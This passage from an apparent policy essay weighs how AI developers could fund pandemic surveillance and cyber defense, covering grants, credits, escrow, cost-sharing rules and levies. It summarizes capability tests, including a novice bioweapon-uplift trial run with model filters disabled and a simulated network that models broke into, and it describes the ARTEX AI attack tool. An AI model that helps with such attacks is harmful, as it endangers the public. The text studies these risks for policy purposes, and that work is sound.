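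The $17.2 million for SecureBio is small compared with the Foundation's grants for health. In August 2026, the Foundation made its largest grant up to then, giving $100 million to an organization that helps people get treatment for hepatitis C, according to Entrevue's *OpenAI finance la constitution de bases de données médicales*. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets. The hepatitis C grant and the datasets may save many lives, but neither is mainly a defense against someone misusing AI.

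The Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, a Chinese news brief from December 4, 2026, reported that the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million. If so, the Foundation was about four months early in approving the amount Taylor had promised, though much of it was still unpaid.

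The larger pledge has no schedule. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025) noted that the Foundation hadn't said how quickly it would give away the $25 billion, and Zaremba later said only "in the years ahead." At $1 billion a year, fulfilling the pledge would take 25 years, or longer if part of that money went to jobs and community programs, which the pledge doesn't cover.

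OpenAI itself has given less. Fourteen organizations, including the Nuclear Threat Initiative, are sharing $1 million in cash from the company, an average of about $71,000 each. In February, OpenAI also promised $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund created by the British government's AI Security Institute for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. That research may improve safeguards but won't add to disease surveillance or cyber response.

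OpenAI also led a $15 million funding round for Red Queen Bio, a biodefense company that designs antibody drugs against dangerous pathogens, according to Under30CEO's *Startup Funding News*. The drugs could protect the public, but OpenAI owns part of the company and will profit if it succeeds, so this money shouldn't be counted as a gift.

In cybersecurity, most of the cash has gone to open-source software. In March 2026, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI announced $12.5 million in joint grants through two security projects at the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source programs. One aim was to ease a burden that AI has created, by helping volunteer maintainers handle the growing number of flaws that AI tools report. As part of Glasswing, Anthropic promised another $4 million, with $2.5 million going through the Linux Foundation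 and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, which looks after widely used server software.

The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund began in 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. It pays independent researchers to study and test advanced models. These researchers can show what an attacker might do with a model, but the fund doesn't pay anyone to respond to an attack.

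### Credits, access and staff time

Developers often give credits, which let the recipient use a model for free. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits under Glasswing, 25 times as much as its cash donations. In December, EconoTimes reported that OpenAI was offering its GPT-6 Cyber models on Amazon's Bedrock platform with up to $25 million in credits.

A dollar of computing credit usually costs the developer less than a dollar. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer offers $100 million in credit, recipients use half of it, and each dollar used costs the developer 40 cents to supply. The gift then costs the developer $20 million, but it could be worth more or less than that to the recipients. A company with a large security team may fix hundreds of flaws that the model finds, while a volunteer who receives the same list may need a paid assistant more than another search.

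Glasswing's first partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, JPMorgan Chase and Microsoft, which can all afford to defend themselves. Their software is so widely used that fixing it protects many other people, and Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. But the $100 million is not set aside for hospitals and local governments. Zaremba, by contrast, plans to concentrate the Foundation's cybersecurity money on organizations with fewer resources.

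Published figures for credits can also be hard to interpret. Scientific American reported that each of OpenAI's 14 grantees could receive up to $1 million in credits, but the Korea Times' *OpenAI partners with Yonsei University for advanced AI research* (2026) put the limit at $1 million for all 14 together. The program's maximum value is therefore either $14 million or $1 million.

OpenAI hasn't stated the dollar value of its main contribution to biodefense. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a program, launched in May 2026, that offers selected organizations free use of GPT-Rosalind, a model built for biological research, and help launching their projects. Fourth Eon Biosecurity is testing the model as a way to screen DNA orders by what a sequence does, which could catch a dangerous design that doesn't resemble a known pathogen. OpenAI has also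 extended access to government partners and to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which works to speed up vaccine development. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is studying whether AI can help its scientists choose better candidate medical treatments.

Scientists still have to check what the model suggests. In its biodefense plan, OpenAI acknowledges that progress in biology depends on laboratories, materials and manufacturing. It asks governments to pay for places to test the results. A free model can therefore add to a public agency's expenses, although the agency may get better treatments in return.

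| Program | Cash | Credits or model access | Staff help |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, AI resilience | More than $130 million in grants near completion in mid-2026 | No stated amount | No stated amount |
| OpenAI, 14 policy projects | $1 million | Up to $1 million or $14 million, depending on the report | No stated amount |
| OpenAI, Rosalind Biodefense | No stated amount | Free use of GPT-Rosalind, with no stated value | Help with launching projects |
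| Anthropic, Project Glasswing | $4 million | Up to $100 million | No stated amount |
| Seven companies, open-source security | $12.5 million | No stated amount | No stated amount |
| AI Safety Fund | More than $10 million, partly from philanthropists | No stated amount | No stated amount |

### How the cash compares with revenue and public budgets

OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to EconoTimes, well below the nearly $70 billion that Axios reported in September. At $50 billion a year, the $130 million in resilience grants equals about 0.26 percent of annual revenue, and the SecureBio grant about three hours of revenue. The grant money comes from the Foundation's stake in OpenAI, not from the company's sales, so the comparison shows only the grants' relative size.

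Anthropic's cash gifts are smaller in proportion. Even if it had paid the whole $12.5 million joint grant, its total with the $4 million from Glasswing would be $16.5 million, or about 0.025 percent of the $65 billion annual revenue that Reuters reported in August.

The resilience grants equal about 1 percent of the combined 2024 budgets of the CDC and CISA, and some of the grant money will go to research on models and young people. But a small gift can matter a great deal in a neglected field. The federal government spent about $500 million on wastewater monitoring over several years, so $17.2 million is a substantial sum for one organization working to speed it up. SecureBio says a system to protect a whole country would need "significantly more money and effort."

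OpenAI would find it hard to give much more from its own budget. It is on track to spend $45 billion more than it takes in during 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), which relayed a report from The Information. The OpenAI Foundation would find it easier, because it held OpenAI shares and rights to shares worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025.

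### Why each developer would rather its rivals paid

Disease surveillance is a public good, so each developer benefits from surveillance that its rivals fund. This gives each developer a reason to let the others pay, which economists call free-riding.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are five developers and that a monitoring program costs $60 million a year. By limiting the damage from attacks, it would save each developer $20 million a year in expected lawsuits and lost business. Together they would save $100 million, so they should want the program. But no developer would spend $60 million by itself to save $20 million.

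Suppose a program costs $60 million and saves each of five developers $20 million. If they split the cost equally, each would pay $12 million and end up $8 million better off. But if the other four agreed to pay $15 million each, the fifth could pay nothing and still save $20 million. If all five reason this way, the program gets no money. When n developers each save b from a program that costs C, the industry gains if n × b is more than C, but a single developer has a financial reason to fund the program alone only if b is more than C.

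The example may overstate developers' incentive to fund the program voluntarily. If courts rarely hold developers liable for misuse, each developer might save only $5 million from the program. The industry would then save $25 million in total, less than the program costs, even if the public gained far more. Developers would have no financial reason to fund it even if they all cooperated.

Free-riding is less of a problem when one company would get most of the benefit. If a single developer stood to save $70 million of the $100 million, it would pay for the whole program itself. Companies also give for reasons that free-riding doesn't undermine, such as good publicity, which goes only to the donor even though its rivals share the protection. But a company that gives for publicity has reason to offer a large, easily announced amount of credits rather than pay for several years of laboratory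 supplies.

The Foundation's charitable mission also gives it a reason to count benefits to everyone, including OpenAI's rivals and their customers. This may help explain why it has pledged much more than any developer. But its mission doesn't give other developers a reason to match that pledge, and they may give less if they expect the Foundation to pay.

### Who controls the money and the tools

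SecureBio also tests AI models, including OpenAI's, to see whether they could help someone make a biological weapon. This makes OpenAI an awkward donor, because an unfavorable result might upset a company whose charity had just given SecureBio $17.2 million.

SecureBio says the Foundation agreed that the grant would not influence what it says about any company's models. SecureBio may spend the money only on detection, and the grant doesn't limit what it can publish. Its testing team has separate leaders and a separate budget. These are good protections for the current grant. But the work SecureBio describes will take a year, and an organization that hopes for another grant may hesitate to offend the donor even if nobody asks it to hold back.

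OpenAI gave a similar assurance about its $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, saying the money would not influence how the project chose researchers, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. This is easier to believe because the British institute already had a selection process and other donors. By contrast, the AI Safety Fund's original manager, the Meridian Institute, has since disbanded, as Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) notes. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers whose members helped to create the fund, now manages it.

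A donor can also decide which dangers receive attention without interfering in projects. The Foundation may spend more on hepatitis than on engineered viruses, and voters can't overrule it. Taylor, who has chaired OpenAI's board since 2023, also chairs the Foundation. Granted AI, in advice for grant seekers, quotes Catherine Bracy of the nonprofit TechEquity, who calls the Foundation "a glorified corporate social responsibility program." Her description is harsh for a charity that has approved $1 billion in grants, but the Foundation does choose its own priorities.

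Gifts of model access create a different dependence. A laboratory that builds its screening system around GPT-Rosalind may have to rebuild it if OpenAI withdraws the model or raises the price. Under Glasswing, participants that use up their credits pay $25 per million tokens they send to the model and $125 per million it produces. OpenAI's plan lets the company narrow or revoke access to its biological models. OpenAI has a good reason to keep that power, since a model that helps a laboratory study a virus could also help someone misuse it. But a health department can't count on a tool that its supplier may switch off during an outbreak. Even users who keep their access may not get help, as Hugging Face found in July when commercial models refused its requests.

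OpenAI partly addresses this concern in its biodefense plan, which says AI should strengthen existing surveillance institutions, not displace them. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) goes further, describing $50 million in unrestricted grants to 163 community nonprofits, which may use any company's AI tools or none. Similar terms would suit biodefense, so that an agency could spend the money on a rival's model, an open model or another epidemiologist.

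Pledges are also easy to withdraw. American courts generally enforce a promise to give money only if the recipient promised something in return or reasonably relied on the promise. SecureBio might have a claim if the Foundation promised to fund a project, then refused to pay after SecureBio had hired staff for it. But the $25 billion pledge names no recipient or date, so nobody has an obvious right to sue over it. State attorneys general can stop the Foundation from spending its assets on purposes that aren't charitable, but that wouldn't stop it from moving money from pandemic prevention to hepatitis treatment, since both are charitable.

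The Foundation's shares could also lose value. A serious AI disaster would probably make OpenAI less valuable just when the country needed more money for its response. Investors in AI catastrophe bonds face the same problem. Even so, the shares and rights would have to lose about 85 percent of their 2025 value before they were worth less than $25 billion. The Foundation can probably afford its pledge, so the main uncertainty is when it will pay and for what.

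### Making a pledge binding

Before releasing a model, a developer could put money in escrow, where a bank or another third party holds it and pays it out under conditions fixed in advance. For the monitoring program in the example, the developer might deposit $180 million, enough for three years, and instruct the bank to pay $60 million a year as long as the laboratories met agreed targets. If they failed, the money would go to another public defense instead of back to the developer. American law requires something similar of coal companies, which must post a bond before they start mining so that the state can restore the land if they don't.

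Escrow protects the recipient if the developer later changes its mind or runs out of money. But it ties up cash for years, which would be hard for a start-up and unwelcome even to OpenAI while it is losing money.

A developer could instead sign a contract to pay a fixed share of its revenue to an independent fund. At OpenAI's November revenue rate, 0.5 percent would come to $250 million a year. Auditors would check the revenue, and the fund could sue for unpaid money. The fund's trustees, none of them chosen by the developer, would decide what to buy. Payment would have to be in cash because credits would tie the fund to the developer's products. Companies that join 1% for the Planet already promise 1 percent of their yearly sales to environmental groups, but they choose which groups to support and can leave the scheme.

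In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would sign a binding promise to give away part of any profits that reached a noticeable share of the world's economic output. OpenAI would owe nothing under such a promise while it was losing money, so pledging a share of revenue suits public defenses better.

Neither arrangement removes the temptation to let rivals pay, but developers could make each promise to pay conditional on the others. In the example, each of the five could sign a contract to pay $12 million a year that takes effect only if all five sign. A developer that refused would save $12 million but lose a program worth $20 million to it, so each would have a reason to sign. This works less well if the contract needs only four signatures, because each developer would want to be the one that doesn't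 sign. A new company could also enter the market later and benefit without paying.

No frontier developer appears to have put money for public defenses in escrow before a release or promised a fixed share of revenue to an independent fund. OpenAI's $7.5 million for the Alignment Project comes closest in one respect, because a government institute decides how to spend it, but it is a single gift for research on AI systems. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already commits the company to contribute to pandemic preparedness when a model reaches the highest level of biological capability. OpenAI could make that commitment firmer by naming the sum and the recipient, and by depositing the money before it releases such a model.

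## Can a developer's share of the cost be measured?

Before OpenAI or Congress can set a fair amount for the company to pay toward pandemic preparedness, someone has to estimate how much AI adds to the risk of an attack, how much of a public defense's cost is due to AI, and how much of AI's share each developer is responsible for.

### What AI adds to biological risk

The best direct evidence comes from a summer 2025 experiment reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. About half, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

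The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference that could easily be chance. AI seemed to help people get further before they failed, and the AI group did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

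Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made a novice about 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical one. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. Suppose that novices' attacks would cost the state an average of $50 million a year without AI (an invented figure), and that this cost changes in proportion to their success in the laboratory. AI then adds $21 million a year at the central estimate and $81 million at the top of the range. At the bottom it saves the state $13 million, which would make the developers' share negative.

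The researchers removed safety filters that members of the public normally face, which could make AI look more dangerous than it is. But the trial could also understate the danger, because the models are now well over a year old and a determined attacker might practice for longer than eight weeks. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials, so they didn't test whether AI helps someone obtain them. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members might have to pay a levy, was one of the trial's two funders, but the funders had no authority over its design.

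The risk of an outbreak also probably doesn't rise in proportion to novices' skill. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with strong records to estimate the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3 percent before respondents learned the trial's results and 0.2 percent afterward. It would rise only to 0.7 percent if a later trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. One likely reason is that the forecast includes laboratory accidents, which have little to do with what a chatbot tells a novice.

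In the first round, a quarter of the respondents put the chance at 0.005 percent or less and a quarter put it at 1 percent or more. If the state had to spend $5 billion on such an outbreak, the expected cost would be $250,000 a year at the lower figure and $50 million a year at the higher one. Someone would still have to work out how much of that cost to attribute to AI.

An earlier survey gives a better idea of what safeguards are worth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes a July 2025 study of 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3 percent. That estimate rose to 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and fell back to 0.4 percent if developers also prevented users from bypassing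 their safeguards and the law required DNA synthesis companies to screen customers and orders.

On these figures, AI adds 0.95 percentage points without the protections and 0.1 with them, so a charge that ignored the protections could be more than nine times too high. But the 0.4 percent figure assumes both kinds of protection, and developers provide only one of them. A government that credited developers with the whole reduction would reward them for screening that synthesis companies carried out. The experts also based the 0.3 percent baseline on the 2028 they expected, so it isn't a forecast for a world without AI.

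The same survey shows the danger of basing a price on a test score. The experts thought the yearly risk would reach 1.5 percent if AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most expected AI to do this after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025. A government that took the forecast literally would have concluded that the risk was five times the baseline. Yet in Hong and colleagues' trial, novices with access to o3 completed the core tasks no more often than those without it.

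Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, put a dollar value on the harm an AI capability could cause. He estimated how many people could make a dangerous virus, how many of them the authorities would stop, how many would try, how often an attack would start an epidemic, and how many people would die. He calculated that if AI enabled another 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan attacks, the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15 percent to 1 percent. The expected number of deaths would rise by 12,000 a year, a loss he valued at about $100 billion.

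A corrective levy of $100 billion a year would take nearly all of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue, which was reportedly $105 billion in the summer of 2026. But Righetti's estimate assumes that nobody adds new protections, and his plausible range for the higher risk runs from 0.15 to 13 percent. Hong and colleagues found no sign that the models of 2025 had reached the ability he describes, though their trial was too small to rule it out. Righetti helped write the trial's paper and the institute's survey, so the three sources aren't fully independent.

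### What AI adds to cyber risk

On December 1, 2026, the British government published the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

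Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median cost of a successful run as $168 for the newer Astra model and $429 for the older one. These figures are useful for setting a price, because attacks probably become more common as they get cheaper, but they don't measure the harm that a release adds. AISI switched off the safeguards, had nobody defending the network and used no real attackers or victims, so it measured none of the four quantities in the first section's formula for expected harm.

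A mistake in setting up the network also gave the models more access than the institute had intended. The institute also didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which a charge for misuse would most need to reflect. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre said the result didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organization, but he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely," that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided.

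Even a good estimate of a model's danger has to account for what attackers would use instead. The AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about as good at cyberattacks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Suppose a closed model adds $50 million a year to expected harm, and an equally capable open-weight model will appear six months later regardless. Releasing the closed model then adds only about $25 million in total. But every developer can make this argument about its competitors, and if all of them succeed, nobody owes much even though their models together have made attacks far more common.

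### How much of a defense's cost is due to AI

A health department knows what its laboratories cost, but the same laboratories may test for both natural and engineered viruses. In an invented example, a system to detect natural outbreaks would cost $700 million a year, and a separate system to detect AI-assisted attacks would cost $600 million. A joint system would cost $1 billion, saving $300 million a year, because the two purposes can share buildings, staff and sewage samples. The rule for dividing the joint cost determines who gets that saving.

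| Rule for AI's share | How to calculate it | AI's share | Left for taxpayers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added cost | $1,000 million − $700 million | $300 million | $700 million |
| Stand-alone cost | The cost of a system for AI misuse only | $600 million | $400 million |
| Shapley value | The average of $300 million and $600 million | $450 million | $550 million |

The added-cost rule fits the externality argument best. If taxpayers would have bought the $700 million system anyway, AI has cost them another $300 million. Pan and Cheng's standard of keeping the public as safe as before would imply the same amount. But this reasoning depends on counting the cost of natural outbreaks first. If a country built the joint system from nothing, taxpayers could just as logically argue that the AI system came first and that natural outbreaks added only $400 million. If each side paid only its added cost,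 the state would collect $700 million and be $300 million short.

In 1953, the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way around this, which is to average what each use adds to the cost over every possible order of arrival. AI adds $600 million if it comes first and $300 million if it comes second, so its share is $450 million. Natural outbreaks add $700 million or $400 million, so their share is $550 million. The two shares add up to the full $1,000 million, and each use gets half of the $300 million saving.

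A lobbyist could exploit the Shapley value because the result depends on how we count the uses. Suppose that officials list seasonal influenza and new animal viruses as separate uses, although either one alone would require the whole $700 million system. With three uses, AI comes first in a third of the possible orders and adds $600 million, but it adds only $300 million in the rest. Its share therefore falls to $400 million, even though the laboratories and their costs haven't changed.

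Whatever rule they choose, legislators have good reason to have developers pay between $300 million and $600 million. If developers paid less than $300 million, taxpayers would cover some of the cost that AI added. Developers paying more than $600 million would be funding influenza monitoring, and could object that a separate system would be cheaper.

The example also attributes every engineered virus to AI, but the laboratory would detect one made by a skilled biologist without AI. The experts' forecasts allow a rough adjustment. If the 0.3 percent baseline risk would exist without AI, then AI accounts for 76 percent of the 1.25 percent risk without new protections, but only 25 percent of the 0.4 percent risk with them. Applied to the $450 million, those percentages give $342 million and about $113 million. The lower figure is below the $300 million minimum because that minimum rests on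 the assumption that the country needed the extra capacity only for AI misuse.

Faivre and Cen describe a similar difficulty with taxing data centers. A utility can measure exactly how much electricity a data center uses, but deciding how much of it is for AI is much harder. They ask whether AI's share should include the electricity used to produce ordinary search results that later become training data for a model.

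### Tracing an attack to a model

The fairest way to divide AI's share of the cost among developers would be to charge each for the attacks that used its model. But it can be difficult to establish which model an attack used, as the spread of a hacking tool called ARTEX showed in the autumn of 2026. ARTEX organizes an intrusion but has no AI model of its own. According to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*, its operators can connect it to many companies' models. In October, an attack reportedly disrupted the European Commission's payroll and other personnel systems for more than 10 days. Martin (2026), in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*, reports that the Commission confirmed the use of an AI tool but didn't identify it, while Politico reported that it was ARTEX. Even if it was, a court couldn't determine from that alone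 which developer to charge.

Investigators can sometimes identify the models attackers used. The FBI examined ARTEX installations that attackers controlled and found that Chinese models were the most common, especially inexpensive ones from DeepSeek. Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* reports that attackers used ARTEX alongside Anthropic's Claude in a campaign against South Korean banks. But some attackers use models through stolen access keys, so the developer's records would lead first to an innocent customer. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* reports that the tool has more than 130 variants and mostly automates existing techniques. A developer could therefore argue that the attackers would have managed without its model.

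One attack may also use several models. Suppose an attacker does $100 million of harm, using one company's model to find a way in and another's to write the code. If the attack needed both models, each added the whole $100 million, and billing each company for what its model added would collect $200 million. If either model could have done both jobs, neither added anything, and the same rule would collect nothing. The Shapley value assigns each company $50 million in both cases. To use it, a court would still have to know which models the attacker used.

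### Market share

American courts have occasionally divided the cost of harm among companies without knowing which one caused it. Judith Sindell developed a tumor that she blamed on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy to prevent a miscarriage. As many as 200 companies had made the drug, and she couldn't identify which one had supplied her mother. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court held that if she sued companies that together had a substantial share of the market, each could have to pay damages in proportion to its market share. A company could avoid paying by proving that it couldn't have made the pills her mother took.

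With thousands of similar victims, each company would pay for roughly the total harm it had caused, even if it paid people harmed by another company's pills. That works because every company made DES to the same formula, so a company with a tenth of the sales probably caused about a tenth of the harm. AI models differ much more. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court refused to divide liability for shootings by market share, partly because guns are not identical and some makers may have sold them less carelessly than others. A developer that strictly vets its customers would make the same argument.

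Dividing costs by market share also weakens a developer's incentive to take care. Suppose three developers of equal size each have a model like the one in the earlier invented example, where a $110 million safeguard saves society $125 million a year. If the three split the cost of every attack equally, a developer that buys the safeguard keeps only a third of the saving, about $42 million, so it doesn't buy it. If investigators could trace every attack, it would keep the whole $125 million.

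*Sindell* excuses a company that proves it couldn't have made the product that caused the harm. That would help a little, because a developer with good records might be able to prove that an attacker hadn't used its model. But California's high court ruled in 1988 that each company owes only its own share. If DeepSeek's models gave an attacker most of the help and DeepSeek never paid, American victims would bear that part of the loss.

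### Computing power, tested capability and open weights

A government that charges developers before any attack can choose another measure. The choice of measure matters more than the rule for sharing the laboratory's cost, as another invented example shows. Three companies have to divide the $450 million. Company A earns most of the industry's revenue and has strong safeguards. Company B is smaller and less careful. Company C publishes its models' weights and earns very little. Independent testers try to use the publicly available form of each company's models for attacks, and succeed 10 times with A's models, 30 times with B's and 60 times with C's.

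| Basis for dividing $450 million | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue (60%, 38%, 2%) | $270 million | $171 million | $9 million |
| Computing power (40%, 40%, 20%) | $180 million | $180 million | $90 million |
| Tested capability (10%, 30%, 60%) | $45 million | $135 million | $270 million |

Company C's bill is 30 times as high under tested capability as under revenue. Computing power gives an answer in between.

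Tested capability seems the fairest basis, but a single test can give misleading shares. A charge based only on Zero Energy would be the same for both Astra models, although the newer one succeeded at less than half the cost. GPT-5.6 Sol's developer would owe nothing for that model, although it might still help criminals break into a badly protected school network. Testers would need a range of targets, including weak ones, and would have to decide how much each should count.

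Anyone measuring a developer's share would also have to treat open-weight models differently. The AI Security Institute turned safeguards off in its test, which overstates the help a criminal can get from a closed model but is the right method for open weights, because users can remove the safeguards. However, neither revenue nor downloads would show how often an open-weight model was used in attacks.

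Gopal and colleagues proposed a simpler rule, under which a developer that publishes a model's weights would be liable for every form of misuse that results, once the damage passes a set threshold. Courts would not have to work out how much each later modification contributed. But the rule could be harsh on the original developer if someone else's modification supplied the dangerous ability, and a victim would still have to show whose weights the attacker started from.

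### How precise the answers need to be

A court hearing a lawsuit needs strong evidence about one attack, so lawsuits are more workable for computer crime, which sometimes leaves records on a server, than for an outbreak whose origin may remain uncertain for years. But the court doesn't need to know how much AI adds to the nationwide risk of a pandemic, or how to divide a laboratory's budget.

A corrective levy needs far more information, and the experts' estimates of pandemic risk differ by a factor of 200, so on present evidence the amount of the levy would be a guess. An insurer faces the same uncertainty but can revise its premium every year.

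Small errors needn't spoil the incentive. In the earlier levy example, officials could have misjudged the safeguard's value by several million dollars without changing the developer's decision.

A funding levy can tolerate the most error. If the cost estimates are right, the defensible range for the joint laboratory is $300 million to $600 million, so legislators who chose $450 million would be off by at most $150 million. The range amounts to between 0.29 and 0.57 percent of $105 billion in revenue. A contract under which developers promise fixed sums to an independent fund needs even less measurement, since the developers only have to agree on the sums.

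Better data could narrow the range. Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard calculation, a trial would need a little over 300 people per group, about four times as many as they had, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6 percent to 13.2 percent. It should use current models and include a group with the ordinary safeguards switched on, because a discount would reward the difference those safeguards make. Cyber testers could also add a human response team and compare attackers with and without AI.

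The incident database that CSIS recommends would be more useful for this purpose if each report listed the models involved, if known, and whether the attacker used a stolen key or downloaded weights. Developers could add how many attempts they blocked and how many they discovered too late. Public agencies could record the hours they spend on each incident and ask their engineers what a laboratory would cost if it served only one purpose. A government could begin collecting these ordinary budget estimates without first deciding how dangerous AI is.

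## Would paying make developers more careful, and would the money reach the defenses?

Suppose Congress charges frontier developers $450 million a year for their share of the joint laboratory and divides the charge among them by revenue. Because the amount each developer owes doesn't depend on its safeguards, the charge gives developers no reason to take more care. The laboratory may also gain less than $450 million, because Congress could cut what it already spends there.

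A discount for safeguards would give developers a reason to be careful. So would the closely monitored insurance that Trout favors, or the charge that Guttel and Porat recommend imposing before any harm occurs. But a charge could also make developers less careful, because they might treat payment as permission.

### When a fine works like a price

The best-known evidence for this worry comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which studied late pickups at ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel. When parents came late, a teacher had to wait without extra pay. For four weeks, the researchers only counted late arrivals. Six randomly chosen centers then began charging 10 shekels, or less than $3, for each child collected at least 10 minutes late, while the other four charged no fine. After 12 weeks, the six centers dropped the fine without explanation, and the researchers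 kept counting for another four weeks.

| Average late arrivals per center each week | Six centers with the fine | Four centers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–16, during the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Late pickups doubled at the day-care centers that fined parents for them, and stayed high after the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say their data can't show which is right. The first is that parents might have feared that the center would expel their child, because their contract didn't say what happened to people who were often late. The 10-shekel fine suggested that they faced nothing worse. The second is that parents had felt guilty about imposing on a teacher's kindness, and the fine turned her time into something they could buy. The fine was also low compared with the 15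 to 20 shekels an hour that a babysitter earned.

The first explanation could apply directly to AI developers, who don't know today whether a disaster would lead to a ruinous lawsuit, a ban on their next model, or neither. If Congress enacted a 1 percent levy and nothing else, executives might conclude that the levy was all they had to fear. Congress could discourage that conclusion by specifying in the statute that payment is no defense in court and doesn't satisfy any safety rule.

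Guilt matters more for the company's employees. Suppose engineers have persuaded their managers to buy the $110 million safeguard because it is the right thing to do, although it saves the company only $100 million. A $5 million discount on the levy would still leave the company $5 million short, and a manager could now argue that the company was already paying the government for the risk. So a small discount might do more harm than none. A $25 million discount would make the safeguard profitable, giving even managers who felt no guilt a reason to buy it. Gneezy and Rustichini saw a similar pattern in another experiment, where people promised a tenth of a shekel for each correct answer on an IQ test did worse than people promised nothing extra.

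The Haifa daycare fine is only a partial guide to how developers would respond to a levy. Parents paid the fine each time they were late, so it resembles a corrective levy that is set too low. A levy on revenue is more like an increase in the monthly daycare fee, because it isn't charged for any particular lapse. Companies also employ people to compare costs, so they may respond to money more predictably than parents running late do. Gneezy and Rustichini expected a large enough fine to reduce lateness.

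Later studies give reason to doubt that fines usually backfire. From January 2013, the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine charged late parents at its 32 children's leisure centers, and late collections fell from about 159 a month to 96. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, attribute the drop to how the town designed the charge, which rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income. The town could also exclude a child as a last resort. Parents helped to plan the scheme, and the town emphasized the trouble that lateness caused its staff. Comparing one year with the next can't show which of these features mattered. Lateness was also much rarer there before the charge, at about five cases a month per center, compared with eight a week in Haifa.

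In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described the Haifa situation to people they recruited online and asked how they would behave. People expected to be late less when there was a fine, and the researchers saw no sign that a fine changed moral attitudes toward lateness. But people may be late more often in practice than they predict in a survey.

A government could test how its discount affects developers by offering it for biological safeguards in the first year and adding cyber safeguards in the second. Independent testers would regularly try to get past both. If the biological safeguards improved first, the discount would probably be the cause. If developers instead neglected precautions that earned no discount, the worry that they would treat payment as permission to be careless would seem justified. With only a few frontier developers, the result would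 be suggestive at best, but it would be more relevant than evidence about parents.

### Prices and fixed limits

A charge lets the developer decide how much risk to create, as long as it pays, while a limit caps that risk. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out when each does better. If the government knew everything, it could get the same result with either, but in practice it doesn't know what precautions cost the developer. If it misjudges those costs, a charge leads the developer to create too much or too little risk, while a limit controls the risk but may make the developer spend too much or too little on staying within it.

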